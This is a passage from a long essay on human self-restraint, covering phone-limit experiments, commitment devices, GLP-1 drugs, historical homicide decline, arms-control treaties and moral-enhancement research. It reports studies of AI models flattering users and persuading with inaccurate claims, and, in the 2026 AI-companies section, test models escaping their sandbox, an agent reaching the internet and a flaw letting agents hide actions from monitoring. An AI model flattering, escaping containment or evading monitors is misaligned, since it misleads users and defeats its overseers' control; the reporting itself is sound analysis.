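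The 31 per cent is a projection, and only the smaller effect was measured. Under the model's assumptions about habit, the effect of the limits should have grown as old habits faded, but Allcott and colleagues point out that it shrank slightly. But many people postponed their limits when they reached them, so the limits probably left some of the temptation in place. A sixth of use is therefore a cautious estimate, and a third is plausible.

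Individuals differ widely from the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the excess at less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. They also warn that the participants were volunteers, that the pandemic had just begun, and that short videos have since become much more popular.

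The experiment shows that people often use apps more than they plan to, and that giving in today makes them more likely to give in tomorrow. It does not show that phones damage self-control in general. Someone who scrolls for an hour longer than she meant to may still keep her temper as well as ever.

### Advisers that flatter and persuade

A chatbot can weaken people's self-control by assuring them that their behaviour needs no restraint. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.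 The models included GPT-4o and some from the Llama 3 family, which newer models have since replaced, so the rate may be different now.

The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. After eight rounds of chat, the people who talked to the flattering AI felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being in someone else's quarrel. In one of these, telling some people that the advice came from a human made no reliable difference to the result.

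In Gillebaart's terms, this is a failure of monitoring, since a man who believes he behaved well sees nothing to correct. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), suggests that this happens partly because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

These experiments measured what people said they would do after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict, not whether they later apologised. To look at longer exposure, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to none, and followed their attitudes to their relationships. It concluded that sycophantic AI has the effect described in its title.

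AI can also change what people want to achieve, which is the part of self-regulation that Gillebaart calls setting a standard. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare in advance. The debaters moved people's opinions by an average of 8.3 points, and the AI by 4.6 points more.

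The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and people were poor at telling them apart.

In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. Giving to charity is hardly a lapse of self-control, and someone who changes her mind after hearing good evidence may be acting more thoughtfully. An AI could persuade a gambler either to stop or to place another bet, so its effect on self-control depends on who is using it and why.

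The effects also faded. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's life, but many people talk to a chatbot every day, and these experiments did not test the effect of months of persuasion.

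### Tying one's own hands

A commitment device supplies restraint by letting people limit in advance what they can do when tempted. The classic example is Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a financial version at a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account had no other advantage over an ordinary one, but 202 clients, or 28 per cent, opened it. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients who were offered the account, whether or not they opened it, than in the control group.

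Smokers can make a similar bargain with themselves. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a scheme in which smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11 per cent of smokers offered the scheme signed up. But those offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at 12 months. If the whole effect came from those who signed up, about a quarter of them quit because of the contract. Giné and colleagues disclosed that Karlan was president of stickK.com, which sells commitment contracts, and that Zinman was one of its research advisers.

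The account and the contract work only if they are strong enough to bind the person who chose them. In another Philippine trial, reported in *When Commitment Fails*, clients promised to save regular instalments and chose their own penalty for missing them. The offer greatly increased average savings, but more than half of those who signed up defaulted, most likely because they had set the penalty too low.

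A limit can also be too strict. People may abandon one that stops them from answering an urgent message, but they can ignore one that they can override at once, like those built into most phones. Allcott and colleagues suggest a short wait as a compromise. If someone has to wait a few minutes before using Instagram, the temptation has time to pass, but she can still use it if she has a good reason.

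### Drugs that reduce craving

A newer kind of help acts on desire itself. Doctors treat diabetes and obesity with drugs such as semaglutide, which imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Some patients noticed they had also lost interest in alcohol. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 adults who had trouble controlling their drinking. Each received a weekly injection of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks.

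The people on semaglutide reported weaker cravings and drank less on drinking days. But a review, *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes*, notes that their average drinking over all days, including sober ones, did not differ reliably from the placebo group's. With so few people and so many ways of counting drinks, some of the favourable results could be due to chance.

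*Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*, a review from May 2026, counted only two other published randomised trials of GLP-1 drugs and drinking. One tested exenatide on 127 patients for six months. Only 58 finished, and the drug did not significantly reduce heavy drinking overall, although it seemed to help patients with obesity. In the other, people on dulaglutide drank about 29 per cent less after 12 weeks than those on a placebo. The researchers had designed that trial to test whether the drug helped smokers quit, and looked at alcohol afterwards in the 151 participants who drank.

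Medical records give a more hopeful picture. In *Repurposing Semaglutide and Liraglutide for Alcohol Use Disorder*, Lähteenvuo, Tiihonen and colleagues (2024) followed patients for a median of more than eight years and found that they were much less likely to go to hospital because of alcohol while taking GLP-1 drugs than while not taking them. Comparing patients with themselves rules out differences in their genes or childhoods. But a patient may start treatment when she is also trying to look after herself, so the drug may not explain the whole difference. Larger trials should help to settle this. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* lists one such trial, which tested semaglutide tablets and was planned for 135 people, as complete.

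If the drugs work, they leave people with less to resist, much as avoiding temptation does, rather than making them better at resisting. A weekly injection is also a kind of commitment device, because someone who takes it on Monday can't undo it when a friend suggests a drink on Friday, though she still has to choose to take the next one.

### Who profits from restraint

A video app that starts the next clip automatically affects everyone who opens it, including people who had meant to stop, while a locked savings account affects only those who ask for one. The company behind the app earns advertising money when users stay, and it can keep testing small changes to see which ones hold them longest. It does not need users to agree that they should watch more, or even to notice that they are.

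This can happen without any ill intent on the company's part. Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that people would choose in advance from features that they would rather be without but use anyway. Both kinds increase the time people spend on an app, so a company that measures only time can't tell them apart. Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for this. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

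One reply is that other companies will profit by selling restraint because people will pay for it. The phone experiment gives this some support. About 58 per cent of participants with access to the limits would give up money to keep them. The limits were valued at $4.20 for three weeks, or about $73 a year. If all of the roughly 254 million Americans who use social media valued limits that highly, the limits would be worth more than $18 billion a year.

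But only 5 per cent of the people in the original sample were already using an app to limit their phone use, compared with 89 per cent who set limits once a survey had taken them through the process step by step. The bank's account and the smoking contract, which people could accept or refuse, attracted 28 and 11 per cent. These figures come from different people with different goals, and a smoker may have good reason not to risk her savings. Even so, they suggest that many people who would accept restraint when it is offered will not go looking for it. Allcott and colleagues also mention other possible explanations for the 5 per cent, including that existing tools are too easy to evade or that the experiment exaggerated demand.

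People also have to recognise a weakness before they will pay to correct it. In the phone experiment, they underestimated the strength of the temptation by about a quarter, which is a mild error. They may be much worse at detecting flattery. In the 2025 version of their study, Cheng and colleagues report that people rated flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. If a company sold a less flattering adviser, most customers would therefore think the product was worse.

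Restraint can also weaken when people turn to whatever they left unlocked. About half of the time that the phone limits saved went to other apps on the same phone. Some temptations come from what other people do, as when a child wants a phone because her classmates have one. One family's commitment does little about that. An American campaign called Wait Until 8th asks parents to promise not to give their children smartphones until the end of eighth grade, at about 14. The promise takes effect only when ten families in the same school year have signed. More than 145,000 families have joined, which shows that many parents want a kind of restraint they can't achieve alone.

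GLP-1 drugs are the best evidence that companies can profit from helping people restrain themselves. Drug companies make a great deal of money from them because many people know they want to eat less, can see whether the treatment is working and don't have to fight their appetite every day. The same companies now have reason to test the drugs against other cravings.

Technology probably now weakens self-control against everyday temptations more than it supplies it. The apps reach billions of people, few of whom use tools that would limit their use. Adolescents are especially exposed, since many have not yet decided how much screen time is good for them and see no need for a limit. The balance is better for adults who know their weakness and want to overcome it. By participants' own reports, both the payments and the limits in the phone experiment did two to three times as much good for people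 who had most wanted to cut down. People with strong cravings may gain the most if the larger drug trials succeed.

### From private temptation to dangerous power

These aids mostly solve problems that people want solved. A smoker harms herself and usually regrets it, so she may sign a contract to stop. A ruler who orders an attack may harm only other people and regret nothing. An extortionist has no reason to want a device that stops him from carrying out his threats, and he might use a commitment device to make them more believable. A drug that removes the desire to drink may leave hatred and ambition unchanged, since it is not meant to alter moral motives.

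Even a leader who fears his own temper can't restrict his choices in advance for a crisis he did not foresee. Help with drinking could still matter, because a sober commander is less likely to act rashly, but it removes only one of the many causes behind Sotos's P.

When a single lapse can cause a disaster, commitment devices may achieve little even if most people use them. In the earlier example of 1,000 careful actors and one reckless one, nearly all the danger came from the reckless actor, and he would probably refuse to use one.

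Some technologies can weaken people's restraint without their consent, so they could also affect someone with an army or a dangerous pathogen. Nobody has tested how a flattering adviser affects such a person, and the quarrels in the experiments were trivial by comparison. If the effect were the same, the adviser would make him surer that he was in the right, and he would probably prefer it to one that disagreed with him.

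## Can institutions restrain what individuals cannot?

The strongest reply to the view that psychology sets the limit on restraint is that institutions can restrain people who would not restrain themselves. A town can keep its dynamite locked up even if some residents would refuse a commitment device. On this view, people are born no more patient than their ancestors but don't need to be, because they can write restraint into rules, pay inspectors to look for breaches, and drill habits into recruits. Schiller noticed that social memory lets knowledge grow while temperament stays the same, and methods of restraint can grow in the same way.

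Commercial flying is a good example. When an airliner crashes, investigators publish the cause, and airlines and manufacturers in other countries change their checklists or cockpits. This meets Mesoudi and Thornton's conditions for cumulative culture. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that about one passenger boarding in 350,000 worldwide ended in death in 1968–77, and one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk fell 39-fold, or by between 7 and 8 per cent a year, more than twice the target of 3 per cent a year calculated earlier for P. Pilots' patience is very unlikely to have improved as much.

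Aviation is an easier case because everyone on an aeroplane wants it to land safely, and a crash leaves people alive who can learn from it. It is harder to restrain someone who wants to use a power, or to learn from a disaster that can happen only once.

### Who ties whom

Odysseus's sailors restrained him because he had told them to. Many writers have described constitutions similarly, as a people's protection against its own bad decisions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster quotes Spinoza, who compared Odysseus to kings who tell their judges to disregard royal commands that break established law.

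Elster once largely accepted the comparison. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) gave independent central banks and regular elections as examples of societies binding themselves, but he took much of this back in *Ulises revisitado*. His friend the historian Jens Arup Seip had remarked that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thought this extreme, but probably closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly acts of self-restraint.

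For example, the French constitution of 1791 barred the king from stationing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. The deputies, whom Louis XVI had threatened with troops in 1789, wrote this rule without him, to restrain the king rather than themselves. A majority can also restrain its successors. If 51 per cent of an assembly favour property rights and expect to lose their majority, they can write those rights into a constitution that only a 67 per cent majority can change.

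A society that did want to bind itself would also struggle to make the commitment hold. Someone who inherits money and fears he will squander it can lock it up for a year at a bank, but a society has no comparable outside institution, apart from international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. When India's supreme court has struck down laws as unconstitutional, parliament has regularly responded by amending the constitution. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster adds that society has "neither an ego nor an id". One part of a person can plan for the rest, but no group of citizens has a natural claim to speak for everyone's long-term interest.

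Elster does accept some cases of self-binding. In 1989–90, Hungary's constituent assembly created a court that could strike down parliament's own laws. He also points out that a rule can have good effects whatever its makers intended.

Survival depends on what a restraint does, whether or not people accept it willingly. A lock that stops a general from launching a missile alone works just as well if he resents it. But if Elster is right that people mostly bind others rather than themselves, each rule needs someone able and willing to enforce it, so it is most likely to fail against whoever is strongest.

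### The long fall in homicide

European states have had centuries to restrain their subjects, and court records show some of the results. A London court of 1278 recorded 145 killings over about 25 years in a city of perhaps 40,000 people, or about 15 a year per 100,000. Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, collected almost 400 such local estimates. The average annual homicide rate in western Europe was about 41 per 100,000 in the fifteenth century, 19 in the sixteenth, 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth.

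The early homicide figures are rough, but the likely errors can't explain such a large fall. In old Amsterdam, as few as one killing in ten may have brought a suspect to court, so early court records probably understate medieval violence. Better medicine explains some of the later decline, but most of the fall came before doctors could do much for a stab wound. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, about half of homicide victims lived for more than a day, and modern doctors could save most of those. Saving them would roughly halve the homicide rate, whereas the European average fell to about a thirtieth of its earlier level.

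The sociologist Norbert Elias offered an explanation in *The Civilizing Process*, published in German in 1939. He argued that as rulers gained a monopoly on force and trade made people depend on more strangers, people risked more by losing their tempers and less by keeping them. Over generations, thinking ahead and holding back became habits. If Elias was right, institutions can raise self-control as well as substitute for it, which casts doubt on premise 2.

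Elias developed his theory four decades before Ted Gurr plotted the long decline of English homicide in 1981, so he did not fit it to that data. He expected nobles to change early because they had to win favour at court instead of fighting for it, and Eisner reports that killings by the elite did fall disproportionately. In *Violence and the civilizing process*, Spierenburg defends Elias against critics, notably German historians of crime, and says many scholars think no other theory fits the decline so easily.

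Eisner lists several rival explanations and warns that scholars devised most of them after seeing the data. One is that states became stronger, so people held back only because they feared the gallows. But the Dutch Republic was a loose federation, and Amsterdam's homicide rate still fell from about 20 per 100,000 to about four during the seventeenth century. Another is the Protestant Reformation, which fits England and Scandinavia but fits Brussels badly. Brussels remained Catholic, and its rate fell from about 20 in the fifteenth century to four or five in the seventeenth. A third is modern individualism. A man who answers only for himself has less reason to avenge an insult to his family, but it is hard to say when people began to think this way.

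The rise in violent crime across the Western world from about 1960 to 1990 is hard to explain with either Elias's theory or the gallows theory, because states still had their police and courts. In England, the average homicide rate rose from 0.7 per 100,000 in 1950–74 to 1.2 in 1975–94. In *Modernity Strikes Back?*, Eisner traces both the earlier long fall in violence and this rise mainly to changes in how often men attacked each other in public, and suggests that changing ideals of how to live may explain both. If so, people can lose habits of restraint within a generation even while their institutions stay in place.

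The decline was also slow on average, at about 0.7 per cent a year from the fifteenth century to the twentieth. Scandinavia's rate fell much faster, from 24 in the first half of the seventeenth century to 0.7 in the second half of the eighteenth, or about 2.3 per cent a year for 150 years. A society can therefore reduce violent lapses at close to the target rate for several generations. But the Scandinavian rate in 1950–74 was 0.6, hardly lower than two centuries earlier, and the rate of lapses has to keep falling if the number of dangerous actors keeps growing.

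Elias's explanation also depends on a ruler strong enough to disarm everyone else. No one has that power over states, and states that had curbed everyday violence among their own people still fought two world wars.

### Restraint without a world government

Governments and scientists have still held back from some uses of power without anyone above them to enforce it.

| Case | What people gave up | How others can check | What it cost | Before or after harm |
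|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-use since 1945 | Using the bomb in war | An explosion would be obvious | For the United States, a possible way out of stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam | After the destruction of two cities |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Air samples and trade records | New equipment, and payments to poorer countries | After the ozone hole appeared, but before most of the harm |
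| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing and keeping germ weapons | The treaty has no inspectors | Little, for states with nuclear weapons | After Japan spread plague in China, but before any global epidemic |
| Call not to build mirror life, 2024 | A line of research | No formal check | Some scientists' projects | Before anyone could do it |

Fear of retaliation helps explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other with nuclear weapons. It explains less well why the United States did not use them against North Vietnam, which had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald credits a taboo that developed after Hiroshima. If she is right, that restraint will be hard to reproduce deliberately because, as Elster observes, political conventions evolve in ways nobody understands well. Engineers and officers have added locks and two-person rules that stop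 a missile crew from acting alone. These safeguards restrain the American president least, because a president can still order a launch without anyone else's consent.

The Montreal Protocol had easier conditions. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Manufacturers could make substitutes profitably. The treaty's members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so countries gained little by staying out. In 2018, scientists reported from air samples that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Violators could do some damage before anyone detected them, but not enough to undo everyone else's restraint.

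The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention, secretly expanded its germ weapons programme soon after signing the treaty. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Inspection would have been difficult even if the treaty had required it, because a vat that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have introduced inspections.

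The convention may still have discouraged many states that had little desire for such weapons. But a single reckless actor can account for most of the danger, and the convention failed to stop one of the two most powerful states. Violations were harder to detect than under the Montreal Protocol, and could do more damage before they were detected.

In the mirror-life case, the call for restraint came earlier in the technology's development than in the other cases. Many of the molecules in living things have two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and life uses only one form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that bacteria built from the opposite forms might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to make such bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed it would be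 safe. Some of them had been working towards a mirror cell, so the limits would apply to their own research too. They had little to give up, because nobody was expected to succeed for at least a decade. A government or laboratory that wants mirror bacteria later could ignore the request.

### What survivors can count

All these cases come from a civilization that has survived, and judging a risk only from survivors is an error called survivorship bias. Suppose that 100 planets each have a weapon that would kill everyone there, with a 1 per cent chance of its use each year. After 81 years, about 44 planets would still have inhabitants. If the yearly chance were 3 per cent, only about eight would. In both cases, historians on the surviving planets would record 81 years of unbroken restraint, and many would credit their institutions.

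Philosophers disagree about how much such historians can learn from having survived. One view is that survival is some evidence of a low hazard, because it is more likely when the hazard is low. Another is that the historians can learn almost nothing from it, because they could not have observed anything else.

The problem is smaller for nuclear non-use, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. A historian in Chile could have recorded a war between the superpowers in 1962. The 81 years without nuclear use from 1945 to 2026 are therefore real evidence, though not very strong. If the yearly chance of use were 1 per cent, there would be about a 44 per cent chance of no use over that period. If it were 3 per cent, there would be about an 8 per cent chance. The record is thus about five times as likely at 1 per cent as at 3 per cent, but it can't show that the yearly chance is as low as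 0.1 per cent.

Near misses give better evidence because people survive to describe them. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few and correctly reported the warning as a false alarm. Restraint succeeded because one man's judgement made up for the monitoring system's failure, so the case gives little support to the idea of relying on systems for restraint.

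People can also count lesser failures, which a list of famous successes leaves out. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s even though a 1925 treaty banned its use.

### Too early to know, too late to change

Institutions often have trouble acting in time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what became known as the Collingridge dilemma. He argued that a technology is easy to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

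Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, for example, when few engines needed it, but they could not prove that small amounts of lead in the air would hurt anyone. By the time the evidence was strong, half a century later, oil companies had built refineries to make leaded petrol and drivers owned millions of cars that used it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in 2021.

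The dilemma does not always hold. The scientists who opposed mirror life could foresee a danger from theory, before anyone had money or jobs at stake. Collingridge advised favouring technologies and decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong. That advice is useful for a power station but much less so for an organism that can spread by itself.

A related claim is that law always lags behind technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

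Some of this slowness is deliberate. In Norway, one parliament must propose a constitutional amendment and a later one must adopt it. Elster treats such delays as one way constitutions slow change. A delay that protects citizens from an angry legislature also gives a new technology time to spread. But old law can sometimes cover new inventions. The Los Angeles jury that found Meta and Google liable in March 2026 used the long-established idea of negligence. Lawmakers can also provide in advance for quick changes. Members of the Montreal Protocol, for example, can speed up the timetable for chemicals already on its list without negotiating a new treaty.

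### AI companies in 2026

AI developers now face the same problems within months instead of decades. Anthropic had promised to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. A careful company that stops may let a careless one get ahead, but the promise was meant to withstand that competitive pressure. Elster might have predicted this outcome, because Anthropic kept the power to release itself from the promise.

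In July, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" addressed the speed of AI development. That month, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training of new models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the July break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

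This restraint cost money. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing power used by the work it monitors. The company's quarterly operating loss had just grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders wanted it to catch up with Anthropic. Sceptics asked how outsiders could confirm that the new safeguards worked, and some suspected that a safety pause could be a cover for a training run that had gone badly.

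The second pause followed another escape in September, when an AI agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access got online and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had other AI agents attack its defences during the pause. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, these agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service through which a model might reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked.

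The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review. Agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

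Both pauses followed harm that fell far short of catastrophe. Like Haldane's burnt baby, OpenAI seems to have learned something from it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, states that the company is also holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. But it names only OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board to review these decisions, and neither is outside the company in the way that the bank is outside the heir.

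In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for outside control. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. A company loses little by admitting evaluators on its own, but slowing down is worth much less if rivals keep going, so it requires an agreement between companies.

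Later that month, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

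In December, the accord's signatories agreed to deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review their compliance. An auditor would be a real gain, because outsiders could then tell a safety pause from a failed training run. But none of these milestones requires a company to stop training, and a company can leave the accord without breaking the law.

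The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a company, test its model, order it to withdraw the model from the European market, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so Europeans are largely binding others, as Seip would have expected. Europeans also give something up, because a company may release its best models late in Europe or not at all.

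The EU's power comes from the size of its market. A developer that wants European customers can't cancel the EU's rules as Anthropic cancelled its own promise, but the Commission has little power over a laboratory that sells nothing in Europe. No Chinese company has signed the White House accord, and any developer bound by neither the rules nor the accord can use a rival's pause to catch up.

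## Could drugs or genetic changes make people more restrained?

Treaties and inspectors limit what people do but leave most of what they want unchanged. At the end of *Icarus*, Russell imagined changing what they want. Suppose, he wrote, that kindliness depends on the glands, and that a secret society of physiologists kidnapped all the world's rulers on one day and injected them with benevolence. The French prime minister would suddenly wish the miners of the Ruhr well, and the American government would feel the same about its political prisoners. But the physiologists would have to take the drug themselves before they would want to do this. Otherwise they would rather win titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits. Russell's dilemma was that only people who were already kind would choose to make the world kinder.

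The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because kindness comes in degrees. A father who is ashamed of shouting at his children is kind enough to want a pill for his temper, though a ruler who enjoys his hatreds is not. In *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed*, Andersson (2014) gives a modern version of the dilemma, arguing that the moral failings that stop people from dealing with global warming or terrible weapons would also stop them from choosing to be improved. But taking a pill may be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a car, so people could be good enough to take the pill but not to give up the car.

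### The case for moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think it is urgent to look for such a pill. They made their case in a 2008 paper, defended it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) and expanded it in a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

1. It is easier to harm than to benefit, so scientific progress is dangerous even if only a few people misuse it.
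2. Human morality evolved in small groups that competed for resources, so it copes badly with weapons that threaten everyone and with problems that billions of people cause together.
3. Moral education is probably not enough to close the gap in time.
4. So researchers should look for means of moral enhancement, which is changing people's motives by drugs, genes or other biological means so that they act better.

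Persson and Savulescu point out that most drivers could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Harm is easier because a body or a city needs many things to go right, and one failure can ruin it. Yet vaccination wiped out smallpox, which had killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and no murderer has done as much harm as that did good. Harm and benefit differ more in the effort they take than in their size, since eradicating smallpox took vaccinators in dozens of countries many years. They also differ because no later benefit can make up for extinction.

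Persson and Savulescu worried in 2008 that drugs to make people cleverer would speed up the science that bad people misuse. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, replies that faster science might be what makes moral enhancement possible. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, agree that putting moral enhancement first could keep it from being developed.

The claim about small groups fits the finding that people's feelings hardly grow with the number of victims. But stronger moral feelings wouldn't necessarily extend to more people. A drug that deepened loyalty might deepen it only towards one's own side, and Russell feared hatred between groups most. People with this same inherited psychology have also built states of a billion strangers.

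As for education, Persson and Savulescu argue that moral progress has been slight compared with technical progress in the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, instead thinks the only reliable ways to improve people morally are upbringing, education and anything that improves thinking in general. These methods have had some success. Childhood programmes reduce delinquency modestly, and homicide in Scandinavia fell steeply over 150 years without any drug. Even if these methods are too slow, a drug would have to do better, and only experiments can show whether one does.

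### Serotonin and the price of pain

Citalopram is a common antidepressant that raises the activity of serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. The psychologist Molly Crockett and others gave it to healthy volunteers (24 of them, according to NEJM Clinician), who also took a placebo and a different drug for comparison. The volunteers were asked about moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill an innocent person to save five. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010) reports that they were more likely to call the killing forbidden when on citalopram, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. The volunteers also played a game in which one person proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. They turned down fewer unfair offers on citalopram.

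It is unclear whether either change was an improvement. A health minister who can't accept a small harm to prevent a larger one may cause avoidable deaths, and someone who accepts unfair offers encourages people to make more of them. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments about psychedelic drugs such as LSD, notes that philosophers have trouble defining moral improvement because people disagree about right and wrong. Citalopram also had stronger effects on people who were already empathetic, who are probably not the people who most need it.

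People's answers to imaginary dilemmas don't necessarily predict what they will do, so Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used real pain. They gave 89 volunteers a single dose of citalopram or a placebo. Each person then made 172 choices between different amounts of money and different numbers of mildly painful electric shocks. Sometimes the shocks were for the person choosing and sometimes for a stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried it out. Leaving aside an adjustment for people's dislike of losses, the researchers modelled the appeal of taking more money for more shocks as

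(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

where κ is the weight a person gives to pain. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ near 1 would give up a great deal to avoid a single one.

Citalopram made people more averse to shocking a stranger. People on the placebo acted as if each shock to a stranger cost them 44p, and people on citalopram acted as if it cost 73p. Over the whole experiment, those on citalopram chose 35 fewer shocks for the stranger than those on the placebo. But the cost they put on a shock to themselves was also higher by about as much, 60p compared with 35p, so they had become more averse to pain in general, not more altruistic. Since the change did not come from less impulsive button-pressing, the drug seems to have altered what people wanted and not their self-control in the strict sense.

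Crockett and colleagues gave another 86 people levodopa, which raises dopamine, or a placebo. On the placebo, people were more reluctant to hurt a stranger than themselves. On levodopa this difference disappeared, and they chose about ten more shocks for the stranger. The effect was weaker than citalopram's, but it suggests that Russell was right to expect that drugs could make people less kind as well as kinder.

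### Twenty years of oxytocin

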